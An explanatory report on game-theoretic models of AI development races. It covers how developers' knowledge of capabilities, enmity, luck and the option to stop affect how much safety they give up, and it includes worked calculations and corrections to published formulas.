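# Variants of the AI arms race model: what developers know, how many there are, and what safety costs them

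## The original model and its three information cases

In this report, an AI arms race is a competition between developers who each want to build a very powerful AI system first and who can speed up by taking fewer precautions. If the winning system is unsafe, it harms everyone, including the developer that built it. Each developer therefore wants the others to be careful but has a reason to take fewer precautions itself. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work out the outcome of such a competition.

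Several later models start from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report published in October 2013 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the first true AI would be transformative, and asked how much safety each developer would give up to build it first. As most people would guess, they found that the danger falls when skill counts for more than haste, when developers care less about who wins, and (in most situations) when there are fewer developers. More surprisingly, developers who know nothing about anyone's ability to build AI, including their own, take more precautions than developers who know at least their own ability.

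Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) say in the abstract of the *AI and Society* version of *Racing to the precipice* that these lessons are a guide to safer development if the results persist in more realistic models. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restated the model while proposing a way to share AI profits, and wrote out the payoffs in a form that makes some of the original's shorter steps easier to follow. They mostly avoid the word "race" and write "competition", because other researchers had worried that talk of a race encourages one. "Arms race" is also a loose label because developers in the model compete to finish first rather than to stockpile anything. The mathematics fits any technology, not just AI, where coming first brings a large advantage and a botched first attempt hurts everybody.

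### The parts of the model

The model has two developers. Each has a capability, c, which is how fast it could build the AI without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. Each picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Safety reduces speed one for one, so a developer's score is c − s, and the developer with the higher score finishes first.

The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The loser's precautions don't affect the outcome, because the loser never finishes.

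Each developer values the possible outcomes like this:

- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − e if the rival wins and the rival's AI is safe
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it

Enmity, e, runs from 0 to 1. At e = 0, a developer doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe. At e = 1, it considers a safe AI in its rival's hands as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues interpret e = 0.4 to mean that a developer regards the other's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity could exceed 1 if a developer preferred a catastrophe to its rival's success, but Armstrong and colleagues set that case aside.

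Suppose one developer has capability 0.9 and takes precautions of 0.8, while the other has capability 0.6 and takes precautions of only 0.3. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.3, so the less capable and less careful developer wins, and there is a 70% chance of disaster. At e = 0.5 the winner's expected payoff is 0.3 and the loser's is half of that, 0.15. (This example, like the other numerical examples below, is an own calculation from the model's rules.)

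Each developer's capability is drawn independently at random, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. Armstrong and colleagues call μ the relative importance of capability. A high μ describes a technology where cutting corners on safety gains little, because going from full precautions to none always adds exactly 1 to a developer's score. If μ is 0.5, that 1 is twice the whole range of capability, and the least capable developer with no precautions beats the most capable one with full precautions. If μ is 10, it is only a tenth of the range, and the more capable developer will usually win whatever precautions either takes.

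The model makes strong simplifications. The rate at which developers trade speed for safety is fixed and the same for both. A disaster harms both equally. Bova and colleagues point out that this disaster need not be extinction, since a severe accident that led governments to ban the technology would also leave every developer with nothing. Each developer also sets its safety level only once.

### Nash equilibrium

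Neither developer can choose a safety level without guessing what the other will do. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing only its own choice. Both players may prefer some other combination of choices but be unable to reach it, because whoever moved first would be worse off.

The race can lead both developers to abandon all precautions. Suppose they have exactly the same capability, both know it, and e = 1. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.99, it wins for certain and its expected payoff rises to 0.99. The other can respond by cutting to 0.98, and so on. One of them can always gain by cutting further until both reach s = 0, where disaster is certain. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers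 might reach equilibrium this way in practice, each repeatedly reducing its precautions a little in response to the other.

Capabilities usually differ, though, and then the developers stop cutting safety before it reaches zero. How far they cut it depends on what they know when they choose. In all three information cases, both developers know μ, e and the rules. The cases differ in whether a developer knows neither capability, only its own, or both.

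### No information

When neither developer knows any capability, neither has a reason to choose differently from the other. Armstrong and colleagues therefore look for a symmetric equilibrium, where both choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. To find it, we can work out what changes when one developer lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

It becomes slightly more likely to win. The extra speed matters only if the two scores were almost level with the rival just ahead, and the chance of that is ε/μ: the wider the range of capabilities, the rarer a near tie. Winning such a race is worth s to the developer, and losing it is worth (1 − e)s, since the rival's AI is equally safe. The difference is es. So the expected gain from the cut is

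ε × es/μ.

Against this, the developer now runs an extra risk ε of ruining a victory that it would have had anyway, and it would have had one half the time. The expected loss is ε/2. At the equilibrium the gain and the loss balance, so es/μ = 1/2, and

s = μ/(2e), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

With n developers the 2 becomes an n, because a developer that wins less often has fewer victories to spoil.

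When e = 1 and μ = 1, the model gives s = 0.5. If both developers started at 0.8, each would have an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.400. A developer that cut its safety level to 0.79 would raise its chance of winning to about 0.51 and its expected payoff to 0.403, so it would make the cut. At 0.5, the same cut would lower its expected payoff from 0.2500 to 0.2499, so neither developer would cut further. If both started at 0.3, each would do better by adding precautions, an incentive that the phrase "race to the bottom" somewhat obscures.

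Armstrong and colleagues argued that the case where developers don't know their own capability was close to the state of AI research when they wrote. Organisations had a fair idea of their staff and resources, but they didn't know how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead there, so they couldn't tell how well placed they were. This argument weakens as a field matures and the route becomes clearer.

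### Private information

Now each developer knows its own capability, x, but only the range that the other's comes from. A strategy is therefore a rule, s(x), that gives a safety level for every capability the developer might have, rather than a single number. Bova and colleagues use a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each developer's rule does best against the other's rule, averaged over the capabilities the other might have.

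If both developers follow the same rule and the more capable one ends up with a higher score, a developer with capability x wins whenever its rival's capability is below x, which happens with probability x/μ. Armstrong and colleagues argue that it would make no sense for the more capable developer to end up with a lower score, since a developer could then improve its chances by destroying part of its own capability.

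That changes the risk of skimping on safety. A cut of ε spoils a victory with probability ε × x/μ. This risk is large for a strong developer, which expects to win, but close to zero for a weak one, because it will probably lose and then its precautions won't matter.

The gain takes an extra step. If safety rises with capability, scores lie closer together than capabilities do, because the stronger developer has spent part of its advantage on precautions. A small cut therefore carries a developer past more rivals than it otherwise would. Write s′ for the rate at which safety rises with capability. A cut of ε overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable, and the chance that the rival lies in that band is ε/((1 − s′)μ). Winning instead of losing is again worth es. Setting gain equal to loss, ε and μ cancel, and what remains is

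es/(1 − s′) = x.

A straight line through zero solves this. Put s = kx, so that s′ = k, and the equation becomes ek = 1 − k, which gives k = 1/(e + 1). Hence

s(x) = x/(e + 1), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

With e = 1 and μ = 1 again, a developer with capability 0.8 chooses safety 0.4 under the rule. It then wins 80% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.32. Lowering safety to 0.3 would guarantee victory but reduce the expected payoff to 0.30. Raising safety to 0.5 would cut its chance of winning to 60%, which also gives 0.30. A developer with capability 0.2 chooses safety 0.1, so if it wins, the chance of disaster is 90%.

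### Public information

When both capabilities are public, the two safety levels determine who wins, with no element of chance. This case therefore needs a different argument from the earlier ones, which were solved by balancing small probabilities. In what follows, the leader is the more capable developer, the follower is the other one, and Δ is the gap between their capabilities.

The leader would like to win with as much safety as possible, since its payoff as winner is simply s. The limit comes from the follower's option of undercutting. To overtake a leader at safety s, the follower has to make up the gap Δ, and it can do that only by dropping to just below s − Δ. It then wins and expects s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it expects (1 − e)s. So undercutting pays when

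s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as es > Δ.

The leader can therefore raise its precautions to at most s = Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. At s = Δ/e, the follower does equally well by undercutting the leader's precautions or by losing. It would prefer to win if the two AIs were equally safe, but it can win only with a more dangerous AI, and the added danger cancels the whole benefit of winning.

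Let e = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower could win by choosing just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2, or lose and get half of the leader's 0.4, which is also 0.2. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would choose just under 0.4 and win, because winning gives it about 0.4 and losing gives it 0.3. If the leader chose 0.3, the follower would prefer to lose, because winning gives it about 0.1 and losing gives it 0.15, so the leader would have given up safety unnecessarily.

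Armstrong and colleagues state only what the leader does. For the equilibrium to hold, the follower must tie with the leader by choosing a safety level of s − Δ, and ties must go to the leader. If the follower chose a higher level, the leader could add precautions and still win (own calculation). In the example the follower's level is 0.2, and at e = 1 it is always zero. Only the winner's AI can fail in this model, so the follower's low safety level does no direct harm, but it deters the leader from adding precautions because the leader would then lose.

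### Comparing the risks

The chance of disaster is the average of 1 − s over all possible races, where s is the winner's safety level. For two developers, this average is easy to calculate. Without information, the winner's safety is always μ/(2e). With private information, the winner is the more capable of two randomly drawn developers. Its capability averages two thirds of μ, so its safety averages 2μ/(3(e + 1)). With public information, the winner's lead averages one third of μ, so its safety averages μ/(3e). These formulas hold as long as no developer reaches full safety; beyond that, they need extra terms. The figures in the table are this report's own calculations from the full formulas in Armstrong and colleagues.

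| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

The zeros arise because the model defines s = 1 as total safety and both developers give up little enough by being safe that they choose that level. They are not evidence that a real project could eliminate its risk.

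Risk is lowest in every row when developers know nothing, and Armstrong and colleagues report that this always holds. In the top row, where e = 1, ignorant developers both choose a safety level of 0.5. With private information, each developer chooses safety equal to half its capability, so one at the very top of the range chooses 0.5 and everyone else chooses less. Even strong developers don't become more careful, because weak ones have little to lose and cut safety deeply. This keeps the weak developers' scores close behind those of the strong, who then can't take the precautions their capability would otherwise allow. At any level of enmity, the most safety that a privately informed developer ever chooses, μ/(e + 1), is never greater than the μ/(2e) that ignorant developers choose (own calculation).

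Public information does harm by making close races more dangerous. A leader with a small lead has to be nearly as reckless as the leader in the equal-capability example, and small leads are the most common when two developers draw their capabilities from the same range. In the top row, the leader is safer than an ignorant developer only when its lead exceeds 0.5, which happens in one race in four (own calculation). An ignorant developer sets its precautions for the average race and doesn't cut them further in a close one, because it doesn't know the race is close.

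Either private or public information can be the safer case. Armstrong and colleagues explain why private information is safer when μ is large, meaning that capability matters a lot. Under private information, only developers with low capability take risks. In a race between two developers, a dangerous winner therefore requires both to have drawn low capability, and the chance of that shrinks as 1/μ². Under public information, a dangerous winner requires only that the developers' capabilities be close together, anywhere in the range, and the chance of that shrinks more slowly, as 1/μ. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 0.05 under private information and 0.12 under public information.

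At low μ and low enmity, public information is safer, by a wide margin in the last row of the table. The report notes this reversal but says little about its cause, which the two-developer formulas make fairly plain (own calculation). When capabilities are public, a follower with low enmity readily accepts defeat, so the leader can take full precautions with only a small lead, 0.1 when e = 0.1. When capabilities are private, safety follows the rule x/(e + 1), which never exceeds x, however small e gets. Friendlier developers care less about winning, but they also put more of their capability into safety, which brings their scores closer together. A small cut in safety would then put a developer ahead of many more possible rivals, and this nearly cancels the effect of caring less about beating each one. Two developers who hardly mind losing to one another can therefore still face a 70% chance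 of disaster, because neither knows when it could safely slow down.

At e = 0.5, the safety ranking of private and public information reverses at a μ of about 1.67. At e = 1, the two are equally safe until μ reaches 1, and private information is safer above that. These results are also this report's own calculations.

Danger rises when developers go from knowing nobody's capability to knowing their own. When they go on to learn everybody's, it rises only under some conditions, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the report. The usual summary, given in the abstract, that danger rises the more developers know about their own and each other's capabilities, is therefore a little too simple. Secrecy and disclosure can affect only the second step, since a policy is unlikely to make a developer forget its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues would encourage developers to share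 what they know about their capabilities if capability matters little and enmity is low, but to keep it secret if capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They doubt that anyone could influence this much, and they add that secrecy undermines the trust that an agreement would need.

The developers themselves also lose from being informed. Before anyone draws a capability, each developer is equally likely to win. With two developers, Bova and colleagues' formula for each one's expected payoff reduces to (1 − e/2) times the probability of no disaster. At e = 1 and μ = 2, that is 0.50 without information, 0.33 with private information and 0.29 with public information (own calculation), so both developers would choose to have no information if they could decide before the draw.

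These results may depend on the model's assumption that whoever is ahead wins, however small the lead. Under that assumption, a tiny cut in safety can turn a certain loss into a certain win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* solves the same three cases using a later model in which the size of a lead can matter more or less.

### Changes that the authors and their readers suggested

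Bova and colleagues classify the original as a static game, meaning that everyone chooses once and the outcome follows. Recent work has moved away from this. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, firms choose how fast to develop and can speed up in response once they detect that a rival has done so. Armstrong and colleagues saw the need for something of the sort themselves. They listed four possible refinements in a footnote, while maintaining that the simple version was enough for useful insights:

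- Fuzzy capability information: a developer has an uncertain estimate of a capability, where the original allows only exact knowledge or none.
- Unequal enmities: a developer may mind losing to one rival more than to another.
- Uncertain safety: nobody is sure how safe a given set of precautions is, or what the outcome will be worth.
- A dynamic process: the developers adjust to one another over time, and may or may not arrive at the equilibrium.

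People who discussed the report online after it came out had further ideas:

- Several rounds: each round's choices reveal something about how the developers judge their own capabilities and the risks.
- Safety that changes over time: a laboratory whose leaders come to believe that their current work could be catastrophic may add precautions late in the race, which is a reason to doubt that learning one's own capability must raise the risk.
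- A regulator: a government enters the model as an extra parameter.
- Reputation: accidents and breaches cost a developer customers, so skimping has a price even before anyone wins.

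## What developers know about each other's capability

Economists call information asymmetric when one competitor knows something that another doesn't. In an AI race, the term covers two situations. Each developer may know its own capability but not its rival's, as in the original model's private case, where neither has better information than the other. Or only one developer may know the other's capability. The original model leaves out the second case.

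The hidden fact may also be an intention rather than a capability. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state knows whether it would use a decisive lead in AI to violate another state's sovereignty, and the other state has to guess. Publishing information about capabilities would not remove this uncertainty.

### Adding luck to the race

In the original model, the developer with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that rule and keeps most of the rest, including the three information cases. Its competitors are two states, and the technology could be a biological weapon as well as an AI. The article grew out of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online in 2023 and in print in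 2024.

They use a contest function, which turns the two scores into a chance of winning. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, developer 1 wins with probability

exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. Only the gap between the scores matters. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A developer that leads by 0.1 wins 62% of the time at m = 5, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50 (own calculation). As m grows without limit, the original rule returns.

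Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high decisiveness when a new technology improves on an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could predict what extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take.

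Luck changes the incentive to undercut, and the balance of gain and loss from the original model shows how. Let p be a developer's chance of winning, and take e = 1. If it cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε × m × p(1 − p). The gain is that amount times s, and the loss is ε × p. When the two are equal,

s = 1/(m(1 − p)), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

A developer takes more precautions when the race is less decisive and when it is less likely to lose (own calculation from the model's rules). Two developers who know they are equally capable each have p = 0.5 and choose s = 2/m, which is 0.4 at m = 5. In the original model, they would take no precautions.

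The table shows a race in which both developers' capabilities are public, e = 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. All the figures were calculated for this report.

| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 58% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 65% | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 76% | 0.83 |
| No limit (original model) | 0.20 | 0 | 100% | 0.80 |

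The risk is a little higher at m = 20 than in the original model because the follower, which takes almost no precautions, still wins about a quarter of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found, in simulations with public information, that risk rises steeply with decisiveness and then falls slightly beyond about m = 20.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about luck in a simpler model, where two states choose only between pausing and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Doubling the technological uncertainty made pausing rational under a wider range of conditions, since neither state could be confident of winning the race. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

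In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues offered luck as an explanation for why leading AI laboratories continued to invest in safety even though they regularly published their capability results at the time. The original model doesn't predict this. If future progress is even moderately uncertain, two laboratories that know they are close in capability may still gain too little from cutting safety to make it worthwhile.

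### Solving the three cases

With no information, Emery-Xu and colleagues found an exact formula for the safety level that both developers choose:

s = μ/(2e[F(μ) − F(0)]), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

This is the original μ/(2e) divided by F(μ) − F(0), the chance that one developer's capability plus the difference between the two developers' luck still lies between 0 and μ. More luck lowers that chance, which raises the safety level. With e = 1 and μ = 1, each developer chooses a safety level of 0.69 at m = 5, compared with 0.50 in the original model (own calculation).

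For private information they also give a formula, in which a developer with capability x chooses

s(x) = ∫ F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ, or 1 if that comes to more than 1,

with the integral running over all values of c up to x. Safety rises with capability and falls with enmity, as before. With no luck, F(c) is simply c/μ and the formula reduces to the original x/(e + 1).

The model is harder to solve when information is public. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that there is exactly one equilibrium in which neither developer randomises, but they could derive a formula for the safety levels only in the limit of unlimited decisiveness, where the leader again chooses Δ/e. They computed the rest numerically. At ordinary levels of decisiveness, they therefore compare a formula for private information with numerical results for public information.

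### When publishing capabilities lowers the risk

Publishing capabilities can correct a developer's false belief that it is behind, but it can also reveal that a race is close.

In the original model with e = 1 and μ = 1, publishing capabilities can make the winner more or less safe. The winner's safety is half its capability if capabilities are private and equal to its lead if they are public. A leader with capability 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.3 when capabilities are private, because it thinks it has a 40% chance of being the weaker developer. If publication reveals a rival at 0.1, the leader raises its safety to 0.5. If the rival is at 0.5, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1. Publication makes the winner safer whenever the rival has less than half the leader's capability, which happens in half of all races. The gains and losses cancel over all races, so private and public information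 are equally risky at these values (own calculation).

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on decisiveness (m). They plotted the risk for e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, where the original formulas give almost exactly the same risk, 0.49, for both (own calculation). Private information was more dangerous below m = 6, and public information was more dangerous above it. They conclude that openness helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology and that secrecy is safer late in the race. In their analysis, having no information is always at least as safe as having private information, but they do not claim a general ranking between no information and public information.

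The paper's explanation is that developers who know each other's capability respond faster to luck. When two of them know they are close, each cuts safety deeply to gain a small edge. As luck plays a larger part in the outcome, that edge is worth less, and both quickly restore their precautions. Developers who know only their own capability can't tell whether the race is close, so they adjust more slowly.

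However, the private-information formula doesn't appear to fit the model when luck matters (own calculation). As μ shrinks towards zero, both developers have practically the same capability and there is nothing left to know, so all three cases should give the same safety level. But at e = 1 and m = 5, the no-information and public cases both give 0.40, while the private formula gives 0.28. This is probably because the formula adds luck to the rival's capability before the rival chooses its precautions, whereas in the model luck comes afterwards.

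We can balance gain and loss directly for each capability and solve numerically, without using the formula. We calculated all the figures in the table this way, for e = 1 and μ = 1.

| Information | Risk at m = 5 | Risk in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Private, published formula | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Private, solved directly | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Public | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Under the formula, private information is the most dangerous case at m = 5, but under the direct solution it is safer than public information. The same happens at the article's own values, e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, where the direct solution gives a risk at m = 5 of about 0.30 with private information and 0.39 with public information. These are only two sets of values, and someone should check the results independently, but they suggest that the advantage of openness in uncertain races may come from the formula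 rather than the model. Luck makes races safer in every row.

The article also contains a smaller error, which affects races without luck. It gives ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e) as the value of μ above which public information is the more dangerous, but the original formulas lead to (e + 1)² instead of (e + 1)³. At e = 0.5, the reversal should be at μ = 1.67, but the article's formula puts it at 2.42 (own calculation).

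Emery-Xu and colleagues draw their historical support mainly from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force already believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles rapidly instead. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had over 1,000. Proof of the real numbers might have prevented much of this buildup. The space race illustrates the opposite effect, in which knowledge of a rival's capability intensifies the race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States, which had given its satellite programme low priority, launched its own satellite within four months.

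They also cite South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a close race that secrecy kept calm, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case where countries that know they are far behind don't race. There is only one example for each combination of secrecy and size of gap, so the history illustrates the model but doesn't test it. The model also leaves out the kind of error seen in the missile case, where the Air Force's estimate was far too high. Developers in the model are uncertain about their rivals but not systematically wrong.

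### When the loser's AI can also fail

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the original rule that only the winner's AI can fail, because a developer that is behind may still run dangerous tests or release a dangerous system. They give the winner's safety a weight γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. The chance of avoiding disaster becomes

γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety.

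At γ = 1 this is the original rule. At γ = 0.5 the two developers matter equally.

One might expect this to make developers more careful, since a developer's precautions now count even if it loses. But it also weakens the link between a developer's own precautions and the safety of its own victory. With no information, the safety level is the earlier one multiplied by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e).

The γ term covers races the developer wins, where its precautions now provide only part of the safety. The remaining term covers races it loses, where its precautions protect the rival's AI. A hostile developer puts little value on that protection, and none at e = 1. With e = 1, μ = 1 and no luck, safety falls from 0.50 at γ = 1 to 0.25 at γ = 0.5, and the risk rises from 0.50 to 0.75. At e = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, developers keep three quarters of the precautions they took at γ = 1 (own calculations).

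The online summary calls this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when others bear part of the harm. The journal article calls it a public-good effect and compares it to pollution. Countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985, which the article attributes to countries keeping a larger share of the benefit when they cut sulphur.

When developers know only their own capability and enmity is below 1, a weak developer adds precautions, because it will probably lose and would still like the rival's AI to work. Fairly strong developers become the most dangerous, and they often win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the overall risk still rises as the loser's weight grows. Their simulations with public information, at m = 5 and m = 10, suggest the same.

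They conclude that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. Although the weaker developers are the new source of danger, the strong ones now have less to gain from their own precautions, so they are the ones who need support to be careful.

### When one developer sees more than the other

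None of the models above covers one-sided information, so the small example here is this report's own calculation. It uses the original rules, with e = 1, μ = 1 and no luck. Developer B knows only its own capability, x, and commits to a safety level. Developer A sees B's capability and safety level, then chooses its own safety level. A wins ties.

If B chooses safety t, its score is x − t. A wins if its capability, c, is at least x − t, because it can then match that score. The probability that c is below x − t, and B wins, is x − t. B's expected payoff is therefore t(x − t), which is highest at t = x/2.

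B therefore chooses a safety level of half its capability, as it would with private information on both sides, but its chance of winning falls from x to x/2. A wins the other races with safety c − x/2, the most it can choose without falling behind.

Suppose B has capability 0.6, so that it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and scores 0.3. Three possible rivals would do as follows:

- A with capability 0.8 takes precautions of 0.5 and wins. With private information on both sides it would have won with 0.4.
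- A with capability 0.4 cuts its precautions to 0.1 and wins. With private information on both sides B would have won with 0.3.
- A with capability 0.2 can't win even with no precautions, so B wins with 0.3.

When A is stronger, it can use its extra knowledge to be safer, because it doesn't have to guard against a rival that might be closer than it seems. When A is somewhat weaker, it uses the same knowledge to win races it would otherwise have lost, and it takes dangerous risks to win them. Averaged over all capabilities, the gain in safety is twice the loss.

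| | Risk of disaster | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information on both sides | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| A sees B's capability and choice | 0.625 | 0.292 | 0.083 |

The race becomes slightly safer, but nearly all the benefit goes to A, and B's payoff halves. B would have a strong reason to hide its work or learn about A's, even though success at either could raise the risk.

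This example doesn't isolate the effect of information, because it also changes the order of moves, with A choosing after B has committed. If both chose at the same time, the 0.625 would no longer hold, because A would be planning to match B's score exactly and B could win every race by cutting its safety by a tiny amount.

Keeping the order fixed and letting B also see A's capability doesn't give a clean comparison either. When B is the weaker developer, it can't win, and at e = 1 it doesn't care whether A's AI is safe, so every safety level is equally good for B. The higher the level B happens to pick, the more precautions A can take, so the overall risk could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67.

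In some contests, the order of moves doesn't matter. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) covers the Tullock contest, in which each player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. With two players, letting the second see the first one's effort leaves both efforts unchanged. The order matters in the AI arms race model because even a tiny difference in score decides the race.

### Does secrecy make developers assume the worst?

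If a government tries to make a race safer by keeping capabilities secret, a developer that can't see its rival's capability may assume that the rival is level or ahead, and cut its precautions to the minimum. Even a developer with a large lead might act as if the race were close, because it wouldn't know that it had room to be careful.

The models partly address this concern about secrecy. A developer that knows only its own capability doesn't assume the worst, because it can compare that capability with the known range. A strong developer concludes that it is probably ahead, and a weak one correctly concludes that it is probably behind. Secrecy does the damage described only if developers are more pessimistic than the facts justify.

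Developers can choose much less safety if they believe their rivals are at least as capable as they are. In the original model with e = 1 and μ = 1, a developer with capability 0.4 would normally choose a safety level of 0.2. If it is convinced that its rival has at least as much capability, with every value from 0.4 to 1 equally likely, its best safety level falls to 0.1, assuming the rival follows the usual rule of setting safety at half its capability. If both developers are pessimists and both know it, safety falls further. Each developer's best reply is typically to devote half the fraction of its capability to safety that the other does, so the only fraction that is a best reply to itself is zero (own calculation).

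Luck limits the harm. At e = 1, a developer chooses a safety level of 1/(m(1 − p)), so even one that is almost certain to lose chooses about 1/m. At m = 5 that is 0.2, half of what it would choose if it knew its rival was exactly level. The objection is therefore strongest in highly decisive races, the same races in which Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend secrecy.

History gives some reason to take unjustified pessimism seriously. Besides the missile case, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued partly because it didn't know how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

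Developers could also keep their methods secret while letting others know roughly how capable they are. This would correct mistaken fears without helping anyone catch up, but only if rivals could believe the disclosures. Khrushchev's boast was a kind of disclosure, and it made the race worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave both voluntary disclosure and espionage to later work, so they compare states of knowledge without explaining how developers would get from one to another.

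## Learning late that a rival has stopped

In the models so far, developers choose how careful to be and then can't quit the race partway through. In *Racing to Ruin*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote in July 2026 and revised in August, developers can choose only when to stop, not what precautions to take. The paper starts from remarks made at the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh study why developers who would all like to stop might fail to do so.

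### A race that ends only when both developers stop

Two developers start even and advance at the same constant speed, so a developer's level of technology equals the time it has spent developing. Either can stop at any moment, and stopping is permanent. A developer that has stopped keeps earning money from what it has built, but it earns less as its rival moves ahead.

The model represents danger as a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. At a hazard rate of 0.5 per year, the chance of disaster on the next day is about 0.14%, and the chance of getting through a whole year without one is 61% (own calculation). In this model the hazard rate depends only on the frontier, which is the technology of the more advanced developer. The rate never falls as the frontier advances, and it drops to zero once both developers have stopped. After a disaster,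 both developers get nothing. It is as if there were a hidden threshold ahead and disaster struck when the frontier crossed it. If only one developer stops, the other continues towards the threshold and both remain in danger.

Suppose the rival has already stopped. If a developer continues for a very short time ε, its own progress raises its profit at every later date by a proportion gε, where g is the proportional growth rate of its profit. It also runs a risk λε of losing all that later profit, where λ is the hazard rate. It should therefore continue only while g is greater than λ. Its discount rate doesn't matter, because the gain and the loss are both proportions of the same future profit.

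For an example (own calculation), let the logarithm of a developer's profit be

2 ln(1 + x) − 0.3y,

where x is its own technology and y is its rival's, and let the hazard rate be 0.5. Then g = 2/(1 + x). It is 1 when x is 1, so progress is still worth twice what it costs in risk. When x reaches 3, g falls to 0.5 and the developer stops.

### When each developer sees the other stop at once

A developer might threaten to race forever whatever its rival does, even though carrying out the threat would hurt it. A Nash equilibrium can depend on such an empty threat. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each developer's strategy must be a best reply from every point the race could reach, including points neither developer expects.

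They prove that no such equilibrium takes the frontier beyond a certain ceiling, the point at which a developer tied with its rival would stop even if it expected the rival to get no further. A developer can't be more optimistic than that about its competitive position, so if progress isn't worth the risk under that expectation, it isn't worth it under any other.

A developer at the ceiling doesn't need to worry about stopping alone. It can work this out by backward induction, which means reasoning from the end of the race to the beginning. Suppose the ceiling is 3, as in the example, and developer A has stopped there while developer B is still going. B gains less from further progress than it risks, so B stops immediately. Now suppose both are still going at 3. A knows that if it stops, B will see this and stop too. If A continues, its best outcome is that B gets no further than 3, and even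 then A does worse than if it had stopped. So A stops, and B can reason in the same way. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument also works for more than two developers, because each one that stops can count on the rest to follow.

The frontier also can't stop before the point where a monopolist whose rival never got started would stop. The model assumes that a more advanced rival never weakens a developer's proportional gain from progress, so the last developer still going has at least as much reason to continue as that monopolist. The two developers can't both stop at the same time before that point, because each would prefer to wait a moment, see the other stop, and carry on alone.

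In the example, g doesn't depend on the rival, so the monopolist also stops at 3. The bounds coincide, and both developers stop at 3 in every equilibrium.

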